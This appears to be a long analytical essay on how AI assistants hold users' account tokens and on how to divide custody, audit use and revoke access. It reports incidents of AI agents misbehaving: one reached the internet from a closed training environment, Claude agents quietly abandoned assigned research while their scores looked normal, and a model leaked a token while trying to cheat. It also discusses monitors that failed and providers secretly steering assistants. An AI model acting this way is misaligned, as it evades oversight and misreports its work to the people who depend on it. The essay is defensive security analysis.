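- running unnoticed inside Anthropic over a long period
- sabotaging research at other AI developers
- sabotaging decisions in major governments

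None of the eight is mass access to consumers' accounts. Sabotage of government decisions comes closest, because officials may use an assistant to read their mail or summarise the advice they receive. But this would require influence in a few important offices, not in millions of homes.

The omission is understandable, because Anthropic concentrates on catastrophes, and a model's sabotage could most easily lead to one inside AI companies and governments. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that such a list can support a conclusion about dangers that are not on it. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then thought about how to deal with each, so its success with those would not be good evidence about dangers it had not prepared for.

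Anthropic also admitted in February that it knew less about how other people used its model than about how its own staff did. Upstox, an Indian brokerage with a news service, reported that Anthropic had also admitted to having no monitoring aimed at sabotage in outside deployments. Closer monitoring would reduce users' privacy, because checking what Claude does in Ruth's mailbox means letting Anthropic's reviewers, or another model, see her mail.

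The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the overall rating for misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic later linked its assessment to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The report argued that catastrophic harm from outside use was less likely than harm from use inside the company, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", mainly because outside use was probably smaller in volume and more conservative.

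That comparison is easier to accept for the models it concerned than for the assistant on Ruth's phone. The August assessment concentrated on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic used both heavily for coding and other work and had no plans to release Model 2. Most of the danger from an internal model naturally lies inside the company. But for the abuse of connected mailboxes, most of the danger lies outside it, because nearly all the mailboxes belong to outside users.

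Anthropic argued mainly that its models were unlikely to be good at acting against its oversight without leaving evidence. If so, the absence of evidence for a dangerous aim is fairly reassuring. But monitoring can miss things. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice that its tests had open internet access until OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look back.

METR published its assessment of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher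 risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They didn't assess access to consumers' accounts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so consumers' accounts weren't its subject either.

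If METR is right, the low rating will become harder to justify as models improve, unless safeguards improve too. The same abilities would make an assistant better at handling Ruth's accounts, so she would have good reason to give it access to more of them.

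## Dividing custody so that no one party can use all the accounts

OpenAI can reach every mailbox connected to ChatGPT because it both stores the tokens and runs the software that uses them. There are several ways to divide that power between companies, machines and users. Some already protect tokens in commercial products, mostly against thieves and manipulated models, while others exist only in research papers. Nearly all restrict who can use the credentials but do much less to stop an assistant from making harmful requests during its normal work.

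### A test for every design

One can compare the designs by listing two kinds of group. An acting group is a minimal set of parties who could together use every connected account without the users having asked. A blocking group is a minimal set who could prevent this by refusing to take part. A blocking group must include at least one member of every acting group, because an acting group with no member in it could go ahead anyway. For example, if either of two companies could act alone, both have to refuse.

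A party counts only if it would refuse a request that the user had not authorised, so a company that approves everything automatically does not count. The lists also leave out phone makers and Google, as the host of Gmail, because they could reach people's mail without an assistant.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, apply this kind of test to an imagined military computing system. The government has ordered the system to stop a program, and its five AI agents have different permissions. Initially no agent can get the program running again alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can. All 10 include the agent that restarts failed services, so removing that agent's permission to restart them would block every group. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand, without code or an experiment, and the result shows what the permissions allow, not how real agents behave.

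They also discuss rulers who divide their armed forces to make a coup harder. They write that dividing control over computers in the same way is useful only if "no single coalition can neutralize every recovery path". For connected accounts, a recovery path is a way to cut off misuse. Ruth has two for her mailbox, one in ChatGPT's settings and one on Google's page of linked apps. OpenAI's leaders could disable the first but not the second. A government that could give orders to both OpenAI and Google would control both. For Gemini's access to Gmail, Google alone controls both paths.

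### A broker between the model and the token

A broker is software that uses a token on the model's behalf, as OpenAI's does for ChatGPT. Anthropic built one for Managed Agents, its service for developers who want Claude to carry out long tasks. In the original design, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, and an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own surroundings. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the replacement:

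1. A vault outside the container stores the users' OAuth tokens.
2. When Claude wants to use an outside service, it sends the request to a proxy, along with a token that identifies the work session.
3. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the service.

Anthropic had considered relying on narrow permissions instead. It concluded that this approach depends on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that the assumption becomes less reliable as Claude becomes more capable.

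The broker hides the credentials from Claude but not from Anthropic. *Authenticate with vaults*, Anthropic's documentation for this beta feature, explains that Anthropic stores each user's tokens and can renew them when they expire. Customers can't read a stored secret back, but Anthropic's systems must be able to for the proxy to use it. If a program in the container exchanges a stored secret for a temporary session token, the new token arrives there in readable form, which leaves a gap in the protection against Claude. Anthropic tells developers to make such exchanges outside the container.

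*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a similar product, Corvic Security Vault, from inside the agent's container. The tests searched the agent's environment for anything that looked like a credential and sent requests to two "echo" services, which return whatever they receive and so would expose a credential sent to the wrong place. The vault passed, but tests run from the agent's side can't show what the vault's operator could do.

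A broker can also enforce rules. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, the broker limits the rate, size and destinations of an agent's requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the broker within those limits. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a separate "wallet" program that holds an agent's credentials. It says every refusal should look the same, because otherwise an agent could work out the rules by trial and error.

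Brokers are in use, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that developers still improvise how they handle agents' secrets, with no standard method. When the assistant's provider runs the broker, the provider can still use the accounts on its own.

### An independent company as custodian

A different company could hold the tokens. A similar arrangement already exists. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, developers can run Claude's code in containers hosted by Vercel, whose firewall adds the credentials to each request as it leaves.

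If the custodian carries out every request from the assistant's provider, this arrangement is worse than the one it replaces. The provider can still act in every account by sending requests, and the custodian can now do so too because it holds the tokens. Since either company can act alone, blocking misuse requires both. A thief also has a second company to break into. Vercel itself lost some of its customers' secrets in the spring of 2026.

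A custodian improves matters only if it can check that the user wanted what the provider is requesting. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to do this with three linked credentials:

- The user's ID token comes from an identity provider, such as Google, and says who she is.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent, and can describe its abilities and limits.
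- The delegation token links the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. The user signs it herself.

A service that receives a request can verify all three. If a custodian required this check, OpenAI could not use Ruth's mailbox unless she had signed a delegation token covering the request.

South and colleagues warn that the identity provider could see which services each person's agents use, and so become a "single point of surveillance". They also suggest that AI companies could act as identity providers themselves. That would be convenient but would probably undo the separation, because a company that vouches for users' identities could vouch for signatures the users never made.

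### Keys on the user's own device

Ruth could keep the tokens on her own computer or phone. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, already offers this to developers. Docker says the agent's container gets only a placeholder, which a proxy on the developer's machine replaces with the real credential when a request leaves. Anthropic's customers can run the same kind of proxy if they host the container themselves.

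A thief would then have to break into each device separately. But, as with a password manager, the publisher of the proxy could still reach every account through an update, and that publisher may be the assistant's provider. The device also has to be on while the assistant works, so if Ruth wants her invoices checked overnight, she has to leave her laptop on.

### Splitting a key between several parties

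Mathematics offers a way to divide a secret so that nobody has all of it. Suppose the secret is 7. Pick a random slope, say 5, and draw the line y = 7 + 5x. Give three companies one point each: (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A company with only one point can draw a line through it to any height on the axis, so it can't tell which height is right. (Real systems use arithmetic with remainders, which makes the secrecy exact.)

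Threshold cryptography uses shares like these without putting the secret together. Each company uses its own share to produce part of a digital signature, and enough parts combine into a valid signature. *Thetacrypt* (2025), which describes software for this, notes that the US standards agency NIST is standardising such methods. The shares can come from a trusted dealer, who then knows the whole key, or the parties can generate them jointly so that nobody knows the whole key.

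If signatures from any t of n parties are enough to use the accounts, it takes t parties to act and n − t + 1 to block. When two of three must sign, it takes two parties to act and two to block. When all five parties must sign, any one of them can block misuse, but it can also lock every user out by going offline.

*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes two further properties that would be useful for accounts. Each approval is valid for one specific operation, so nobody can use permission to open an invoice to send an email. Each contribution to an approval identifies the party that made it, so a company that approved a forbidden request could not later deny it.

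Most OAuth tokens don't fit this scheme because they work for anyone who has a copy. If three custodians jointly decrypted Ruth's token, the system that received it could keep it. *Crypto-Book* (2014), an early design for anonymous online identities, had to deal with a related problem. It spread people's keys over several servers, which checked users through their Facebook or PayPal accounts. A dishonest server could have impersonated a user by passing her token to the other servers, so each server got a token that only it could use. This wouldn't protect a mailbox, because each server's token would open it.

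A better solution is to tie the token to a signing key, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, names two existing methods for this, DPoP and mutual TLS, although its own basic version uses ordinary tokens for simplicity. If several companies each held part of the signing key, enough of them would have to help sign each request to Google. This combination is an inference from separate techniques, and Google would have to accept such tokens.

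Split keys are much more developed in cryptocurrency. *SoK* (2024), a review of cryptocurrency wallets, describes some that require several parties to cooperate before anyone can spend. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 works on AI agents that use blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and compares more than 20 systems on 13 characteristics, including who holds the keys and how users recover from mistakes. According to Algithami, developers have moved towards split keys because whoever has the private key controls the money and nobody can reverse a payment.

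Custody is easier to divide for blockchain accounts than for email, because a blockchain already checks a signature before every payment. But the parties that share a key still have to know what they are approving. Algithami proposes a standard format for stating what the user wants and another for recording why a system allowed or refused a transaction. Custodians of mailboxes would need similar formats.

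### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can also send outsiders a signed statement of which program is running, called attestation. *DelegaTEE* (Matetic, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) uses Intel's version to let people share accounts without sharing passwords. The account owner gives the sealed program her password and rules for its use, and the program logs in for the other person and enforces the rules. Matetic and colleagues built this only as a research prototype, for email, restricted websites, online banking and PayPal.

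An AI provider could put its broker in such hardware, so that even its own engineers couldn't take the tokens out. Apple and Meta already process some AI requests in protected hardware. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that attestation can't establish that a secret model behaves correctly, and that most commercial systems can't withstand an attacker with physical access to the machines. The provider usually has that access, or rents from a company that does. Protected hardware should make secret misuse harder for one engineer, but it offers weaker protection against a determined chief executive or a state that controls the data centre.

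### Limits that the mail service or bank enforces

Google and Ruth's bank can restrict what a token can do even if someone has taken full control of the assistant's provider. OAuth lets them do this, but *OpenPort Protocol* notes that the standard doesn't require narrow permissions or extra checks before risky changes.

South and colleagues recommend starting with fixed rules that limit which files, folders or services an agent may use, because ordinary software can enforce those rules exactly. Plain-language instructions are easier to write but too ambiguous to rely on. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate a user's wishes into fixed rules for the user to check. However, a steered model could write rules that allow too much access, and a busy user might not notice.

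If tokens are short-lived and bound to one machine, a stolen copy expires quickly and won't work on another machine. This would have made the tokens taken from Drift much harder to use, but it doesn't restrict whoever controls the machine the tokens are bound to.

**Caps on the total.** Limits on each customer don't limit the total, so a host could also cap what one provider does across all accounts. Suppose ChatGPT normally opened 5 million mailboxes a day and Google allowed it 6 million. Searching another 100 million on top of that normal use would take at least 100 days. But the cap would achieve little if most users had ChatGPT check every new message, because it would then normally open nearly every mailbox each day.

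**Services could require fresh approval for serious acts.** Google could ask Ruth to approve on its own page before an assistant sent mail to all her contacts, and her bank could do the same in its own app before a large payment. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who see too many requests approve them without reading. The requests would still give some protection. If 3% of people approved anything, a holder who tried to send a message from 100 million accounts would succeed with 3 million, but the other 97 million people would see a request they didn't expect.

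Read-only permissions, expiring tokens and payment limits are already common. Capping one provider's total access across all mailboxes, and requiring the host to approve each serious action an assistant takes, are still mostly ideas.

### Three designs compared

The provider's own vault is the usual arrangement today. In the second design, an outside custodian holds the tokens and obeys the provider. The third is hypothetical and combines several of the techniques above. It would work like this for Ruth:

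1. OpenAI and two independent custodians each hold a share of a signing key, and any two shares are enough to sign.
2. Google issues a token that works only for requests signed with that key.
3. Ruth signs a task on her phone, such as "look for invoices in new mail until 30 April, and send nothing".
4. When ChatGPT wants to open a message, OpenAI supplies one part of the signature. A custodian checks the request against Ruth's task and supplies another part.
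5. Google checks the complete signature and returns the message.

Ruth's phone can be off while this happens. One custodian can also be out of action without interrupting the task.

If OpenAI alone could update the app that signs Ruth's tasks, it could make every phone sign tasks that nobody had requested, and the custodians would approve them. OpenAI could then once again use all the accounts on its own, despite the split key. The design must therefore also require two of the three companies to approve each update to the app.

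| Design | Acting groups | Blocking groups | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own vault | Provider | Provider | Usual for mainstream assistants |
| Custodian that obeys the provider | Provider; custodian | Provider and custodian together | In use for some developers' agents |
| Two-of-three key | Any two of the three companies | Any two of the three companies | In use for cryptocurrency, hypothetical for mailboxes |

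Suppose each company independently has a 5% chance per year of falling under a malicious holder's control. The yearly chance that someone could use all the accounts is 5% with the provider's own vault, almost 10% with the obedient custodian and 0.7% with the two-of-three key. These figures are illustrative, and they depend heavily on the companies being independent. If the three companies shared a weakness with a 1% yearly chance of exposing them all, the 0.7% would rise to 1.7%.

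Sahoo and Shenk therefore recommend counting what parties have in common, such as a login system, a cloud provider or a country, as well as the parties themselves. For this purpose, two companies count as one party if they depend on the same administrator for their logins or take orders from the same government.

| Holder | Provider's own vault | Custodian that obeys the provider | Two-of-three key |
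|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | Can order the use of every account | Same, by sending requests to the custodian | Needs help from a custodian |
| Insider | Needs control of the broker or the serving software | Can work at either company | Needs an accomplice at another company |
| State | Has to compel or break into one company | Can choose the easier of two | Has to compel or break into two |
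| Misaligned model | Has to escape its task and take over the broker | Same, or take over the custodian's systems | Has to take over systems at two companies |

The two-of-three key would help most against an insider, who would have to recruit someone at another company without being reported. Its value against a state depends on where the key holders are. If OpenAI and both custodians were American, the US government would only have to send two orders instead of one. Putting the custodians in two other countries would make it harder for a government to compel two key holders in secret, although two cooperating governments could still do it.

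A misaligned model could defeat the separation between the three companies if all of them used it to write their security software and review requests, because its copies could work toward the same aim inside each company.

### A steered assistant doesn't need the keys

All these designs have a serious limit. They can stop someone from using the keys outside a user's task, but they can't stop a steered assistant from doing harm while carrying out the task.

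Ruth has asked ChatGPT to find invoices in her new mail. A custodian can confirm that each request to open a message belongs to that task. But ChatGPT has to open each message to check whether it contains an invoice. If someone at OpenAI has also steered it to look for criticism of a government minister, it will send Google and the custodian the same requests as it would for invoices alone. Both will approve them, and the messages' text will reach OpenAI's servers.

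In all three designs, the provider can act alone on anything within users' standing tasks. If most users let the assistant read every new message, the provider can read most of their incoming mail, including password-reset messages. A split key would still stop the provider from searching old mail that no task covers, or from sending anything when the user has allowed only reading.

Rescorla explains that users of an agent give its provider the ability to act as them. A malicious provider can write harmful instructions itself and send them to the agent's tools in the model's place, without corrupting the model. A custodian would see an ordinary request from the assistant whether the instructions came from the provider or from a corrupted model.

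### Designs that also restrict steering

Requiring the user's approval limits steering when she can see the whole action. If Google shows Ruth the exact email and its recipients before sending, a steered assistant can't secretly write to her clients. If she sees only "ChatGPT wants to send a message", she doesn't have enough information to know whether to refuse. Approval is much less useful for reading, because she can't approve every message she wants the assistant to read for her, and the assistant needs no permission to leave something out of a summary.

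Narrow permissions enforced by the host are a more promising way to limit what an assistant can read. If Google let Ruth share only messages from the 30 suppliers she had listed, even a disloyal assistant could not use that permission to read emails from her lawyer. This protects against both theft and steering, and it doesn't depend on the provider's honesty. But Ruth would have to keep the list up to date, and she could no longer ask the assistant about the rest of her mailbox.

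Letting users choose among models reduces the number of people one provider can steer. An independent custodian could hold a user's account permissions and let them switch from ChatGPT to Claude without reconnecting their accounts. If users were spread evenly over five providers, each provider could steer the assistants of 20% of them. But people who use several assistants expose their mail to several companies.

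The same problem arises if one company's model checks another's proposed actions. A harmful email would go out only if both models were steered the same way. If each model independently has a 5% chance of being steered, the chance that both are is 0.25%. But if both models read the mailbox, the chance that at least one has been steered is almost 10%. Checking by a second model therefore works much better for sending and paying than for reading.

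A model that runs on the user's own equipment stays the same until the user replaces it, and people can test it. Rescorla points out that the provider of a remote model can change its behaviour at will and even target particular users. A local model could still have a secret loyalty from training, because nobody can read its weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. The most capable models also need more computing power than a laptop has.

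*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) proposes a way to detect a secretly replaced model. Each agent's digital identity would include a fingerprint of its model and measurements of how it normally behaves, and a mismatch would suggest that someone had swapped the model. A separate part of the identity would tie the agent's authority to a human for a limited time. The mismatch check could expose a provider that served an altered model to selected users, if the alteration changed the measured behaviour enough. It would not detect a model that was already disloyal when it was registered.

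### The power this gives to hosts

Letting account hosts such as Google or a bank enforce strong limits on AI assistants also gives those hosts more power. They can refuse an assistant access to protect their own business, even when users don't need the protection.

*Delegation Rights* models the consequences as a bargain between a user, an agent's provider and a platform. The user and the provider first invest in making the agent work on the platform, and then all three divide the gains. Each receives its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds by joining the others, taken across every order in which the three could join.

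A simplified example shows why a platform's veto discourages investment in agents. Suppose an agent creates a gain of $12 and costs its provider $5 to develop. If the platform can veto the agent, then the user, the provider and the platform must all agree before anyone gains, and each receives $4. The provider would lose $1, so it doesn't build the agent. If the user has a right to use the agent without the platform's consent, she and the provider receive $6 each, and the provider makes $1 by building it.

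Giving users an unconditional right has a different drawback, which is that agents can overload a platform or expose other people's information, and their providers don't bear all of that harm. *Delegation Rights* contrasts two disputes to show how much the effects of agents vary. In the dispute between Amazon and the search company Perplexity, an agent may save shoppers a lot of effort. In the dispute between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the assistant Doubao, an agent in one person's account also handles messages from people who never agreed to it.

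The paper proposes a compromise that would protect certified agents but still let a platform refuse one that broke the rules. Its supporting simulations use invented values and aren't estimates of any real dispute. Certification would also give the certifier power. If the certifier answered to the government, for example, the government could favour an obedient assistant by withholding certificates from competing assistants.

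A wholly discretionary veto could also undermine the division of custody. If Google made outside assistants too inconvenient to use with Gmail, many people would probably switch to Gemini. Google would then both host their mailboxes and provide the assistant, and no other company could refuse the assistant access.

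## Auditing across accounts and cutting off access

Even with divided custody, a steered assistant can do harm within the tasks users have given it, so someone has to notice the misuse and stop it. Ruth would have trouble noticing it because she sees only her own account.

### What one user's log can't show

Suppose someone has steered ChatGPT to alter 1 in every 1,000 actions, for instance by leaving a message out of a summary. If the assistant performs 200 actions a year for one user, there is an 82% chance (0.999^200) that it alters none of them, so she could check her whole log and find nothing wrong. An auditor who drew 3,000 actions at random from all users would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3,000) of drawing at least one altered action. That sample would be large enough whether the assistant had a million users or a billion.

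Ruth might also see an altered act and not suspect anything. Suppose ChatGPT leaves 1% of one party's campaign emails out of users' summaries, and 1.2% of the other party's. If she gets 100 emails a year from each party, she can expect about one omission from each, and either could be a reasonable choice. An auditor who compared about 43,000 emails from each party would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

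OpenAI found that when agents work on one task for hours or days, monitoring individual actions no longer reveals the intent of the whole run. An auditor of connected accounts would face a larger version of this problem, because they would also have to compare actions from different users' tasks.

### A few targets among millions

Random sampling is unlikely to catch a holder who targets only a few people. If 100 of 100 million accounts are targets, a sample of 3,000 accounts has about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to sample almost 3 million accounts, and would still have to find the misuse inside them.

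Concentrating audits on likely targets works much better. Suppose 50,000 of the accounts belong to legislators, judges, journalists and others whom a holder might want to watch, and all 100 targets are among them. A sample of 3,000 from this group would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one target. But somebody would first have to compile a list of these people's accounts, and that list would also be very useful to a holder. Officials could volunteer for audits instead, but a holder who learned their names could avoid those accounts.

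The auditor could also look for whatever was used to select the victims. A holder who targets 100 people has to give some system a way to pick them out, perhaps a list, a search rule or an edited instruction. Finding that one item in the provider's software may be easier than finding its effects in 100 accounts. But if the selection is in the model's weights, the auditor has no such item to read, and the audits for secret loyalties described earlier mostly failed when auditors could only talk to the model.

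### What an auditor has to recognise

The 95% figure assumes that the auditor recognises every altered act she sees. If she recognises only 1 in 10, she needs 30,000 acts for the same chance. If she also wrongly suspects 1% of honest acts, she will get about 300 false alarms and 3 real cases from those 30,000.

To judge a summary, the auditor needs the original messages, Ruth's request and the instructions the assistant was following, because she can spot an omission only by comparing the summary with the messages. Secret reading is harder to detect, because the assistant may open the right messages and find the right invoices while other software copies the text elsewhere. To catch that, the auditor would have to trace where data goes inside the provider's systems.

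Theft of tokens is easier to detect, because two companies have records of each request. Google can count the requests that arrive with OpenAI's tokens, and OpenAI can match its own requests to users' tasks. If Google counts 1,000,000 and OpenAI can account for only 999,900, the other 100 need an explanation. A thief who used his own software to send requests with copied tokens would cause such a mismatch. An executive who controlled OpenAI's records could invent a task for every request, so the check would be much stronger if users signed their tasks.

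Auditors can also dismiss valid warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes treated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Monitors that stop working

The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes how a filter for biological risks did not run on one of Anthropic's systems for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, without anyone noticing. The system collects feedback on Anthropic's models and involved about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. A setting meant for internal tests had switched off both blocking and logging, so there were no warnings to review. Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations, and people checked 62 that it flagged. They found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

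In another case from the same post, a group of Claude agents doing safety research shared a notebook. One agent decided to stop looking for new techniques and wrote this in it, and others followed. The automatic scores looked normal throughout. Three days later, somebody who thought progress was slow read the notebook.

Both failures happened at a company that was trying to monitor its models. An insider who wanted to search users' mail could deliberately switch off a monitor, and colleagues might think it was the same kind of mistake. The post recommends separate switches for blocking and logging, and regularly testing each monitor with a known violation to check that it raises the alarm. An auditor could test the monitoring of connected accounts by setting up test mailboxes and having someone access them without permission at unannounced times.

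### Who keeps the records

The provider has the fullest records, since only it logs what Ruth asked, what the model answered and when its software used her token. A holder who controls the provider can also change those records. OpenAI can't change Google's records, which show every request to her mailbox but not what ChatGPT told her or why it opened a message. When the assistant is Gemini and the mailbox is Gmail, Google keeps both sets of records.

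An independent body could receive copies of both companies' records as events happen, so that neither company could rewrite them later. But if the copies included people's mail, this body would become another place where someone could read everyone's accounts. It could avoid that by storing only fingerprints of the records, a method already used for websites' security certificates.

### Certificate transparency

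When Ruth's browser connects to Gmail, it checks a certificate to confirm that the server belongs to Google. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browsers trust many such authorities, and any of them could issue a certificate for Google's sites. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued one without Google's knowledge. Someone used the false certificate to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The fraud went undetected for weeks.

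Google engineers then designed certificate transparency, which works as follows:

1. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs that several organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate.
3. Browsers such as Chrome reject a new certificate that comes without these promises.
4. Website owners search the logs for certificates that they never requested.

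The logs are append-only, meaning operators can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without being detected. This relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change if the data changes even slightly. The log hashes every certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. The operator signs and publishes it. If the operator later altered an old certificate, the final hash would no longer match, and anyone who had kept the earlier one could prove it. Proving that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one takes only about 30 hashes, since 2^30 is just over a billion.

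In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not authorised. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it, apparently as a test. Symantec dismissed the employees responsible, and Chrome stopped trusting its certificates after further failings came to light.

With a similar log for AI assistants, Google could refuse to open Ruth's mailbox until OpenAI proved it had logged the request. The public entry would be a hash of the request's details combined with a random number, so outsiders couldn't guess the contents. Ruth's phone would have the details and could check each entry against the tasks she had set. This design is inferred from certificate transparency, and no mainstream assistant is known to use it for account access.

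An append-only log stops entries from being changed later, but it doesn't ensure that they were true when written. If OpenAI looked for both invoices and criticism of a minister but recorded only "looked for invoices", that misleading entry would stay in the log. A dishonest operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, so independent watchers have to compare the final hashes they receive.

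Logging the software as well would restrict some kinds of steering. Apple keeps a public, append-only log of the software on the servers that handle some of its devices' AI requests, and a device sends data only to servers running software from that log. If an AI provider logged its standing instructions and model versions this way, it couldn't secretly use different ones for selected users. The log still wouldn't show whether a model that everyone used had a secret loyalty.

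### Two people for privileged access

A company can also prevent any one employee from using the token store or changing the serving software alone. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. An engineer requests access to a particular system and gives a reason.
2. A second authorised person checks the reason and approves or refuses.
3. If the second person approves, the system issues a temporary credential that works only for that job.
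4. A log that neither of them can edit records both names and what the engineer did.

The US National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden had copied a large number of secret files.

Suppose 50 employees have privileged access, and each independently has a 1% chance in any year of being willing to misuse it. There is a 39% chance that at least one of them is willing, but only a 9% chance that at least two are. Those two would also have to find each other, and approaching an honest colleague could expose them.

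The rule gives less protection when the second person approves requests without reading them, or when an intruder has stolen two people's logins. It is weakest against a chief executive, who can give both employees a false reason or choose who approves. An AI reviewer doesn't solve this if the person requesting access can change the reviewer's instructions. Two copies of the same model should count as one person, because they may share a hidden aim.

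The second person can work outside the company. With Customer Lockbox, a Microsoft feature for business customers, Microsoft's engineers need the customer's approval before they open the customer's data to fix a problem. But Microsoft says legal demands don't trigger these approval requests, so the feature doesn't protect against a state that compels the company.

### Auditing without reading everyone's mail

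An auditor who checks 3,000 acts may have to read thousands of private messages, many of them from people who never agreed to use an assistant. A provider that doesn't want an audit can also use privacy as an excuse to refuse one. Several methods can reduce the conflict between auditing and privacy, but each makes some kinds of misuse harder to find.

An auditor can compare Google's count of requests with OpenAI's using only times and reference numbers, without seeing any messages. This is probably the least intrusive useful audit. It can expose the use of stolen tokens, but it can't detect whether an assistant slanted a summary.

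**Invented users.** An auditor can fill test mailboxes with made-up mail and read everything the assistant does there. If several of the mailboxes belonged to fictional judges, they might reveal whether someone had steered the assistant to look for judges. The test wouldn't work if whoever steered it worked from a list of real names, or if the model could tell that the mailboxes were fake.

**Automated review.** A model could check users' real conversations inside protected hardware and release only its warnings. People would then read conversations only when the model flagged a problem. The auditor would have to trust the reviewing model, which should come from a company other than the one being audited.

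**Noisy statistics.** Differential privacy means adding random noise to published figures so that they reveal very little about any one person. For a simple count of users, noise with a standard deviation of 14 would ensure that including Ruth made any given published result at most about 11% more likely. If ChatGPT had left one party's emails out of 1,200 users' summaries and the other party's out of 1,000, the difference would still be obvious. But if a holder targeted only Ruth, the noise would hide the effect on the count.

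### Who can cancel access, and how fast

Once an audit finds misuse, several parties can revoke tokens. The speeds in the table are estimates, based partly on how quickly companies acted in past breaches.

| Who | What they can cut off | Likely speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Her own permissions, one by one | Minutes | She has to know that something is wrong |
| Her employer's administrator | Everyone's connected work accounts | Minutes to hours | No power over private accounts |
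| OpenAI | Every token it stores | Hours | No help if its leaders are the holder |
| Google | Every token it has issued to OpenAI | Hours | Covers only Google accounts |
| A court or regulator | Whatever it can order a company to cancel | Days or longer | Limited power abroad |

Revoking a refresh token doesn't always end access at once. Some services check only whether an access token has a valid signature and hasn't expired, so an access token issued before the revocation may keep working until it expires, often for up to an hour.

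If OpenAI were the problem, each service would have to cut it off separately. Google and Microsoft presumably host most of the connected mailboxes, so they could end most of the access to mail. Where an assistant uses a saved password or a signed-in browser, the service would have to end the user's own sessions or make her change her password.

### Stopping a model doesn't cancel its tokens

A provider can also stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on the company's research computers and can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI deploys 'Control Room' control system") explains how it works. Monitoring software sends the job's number to Control Room. When the job next asks the model for output, the system running the model checks whether the job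 still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions.

Control Room also fails more safely than Anthropic's filter, which let everything through when it broke. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

The 35-second figure applies to research jobs, while ChatGPT runs on separate, more centralised systems. 凤凰网 reports that, according to OpenAI, these systems have their own way to take a model offline, but it does not report how long that takes.

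OpenAI had good reason to want a reliable off switch. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a closed training environment found a way to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

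If an assistant took 200 actions a year in each of 100 million users' accounts, it would average about 22,000 actions in 35 seconds and 5.7 million in two and a half hours.

Stopping the model would interrupt a misaligned or steered assistant, but a thief who had copied the tokens could keep using them with his own software. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions an internal OpenAI model that published a researcher's GitHub token while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. Even with that model switched off, anyone who had copied the token could have kept using it until someone cancelled it at GitHub.

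Cancelling the tokens would shut out everyone who used them to access the accounts, including a thief, but a steered model could still mislead users in conversation. In a serious case, a provider would need to both cancel the tokens and take the model out of service.

American politicians have focused on stopping models. Stan describes a bill that would let the homeland security secretary order a dangerous AI system to be slowed or shut down, and another that would leave the off switch with the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom of California has told state officials to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Experts doubt that a switch would be enough, partly because large models run in many data centres, some of which the developer may not control. None of these measures, as Stan describes them, deals with users' tokens.

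### What a mass cut-off would do to users

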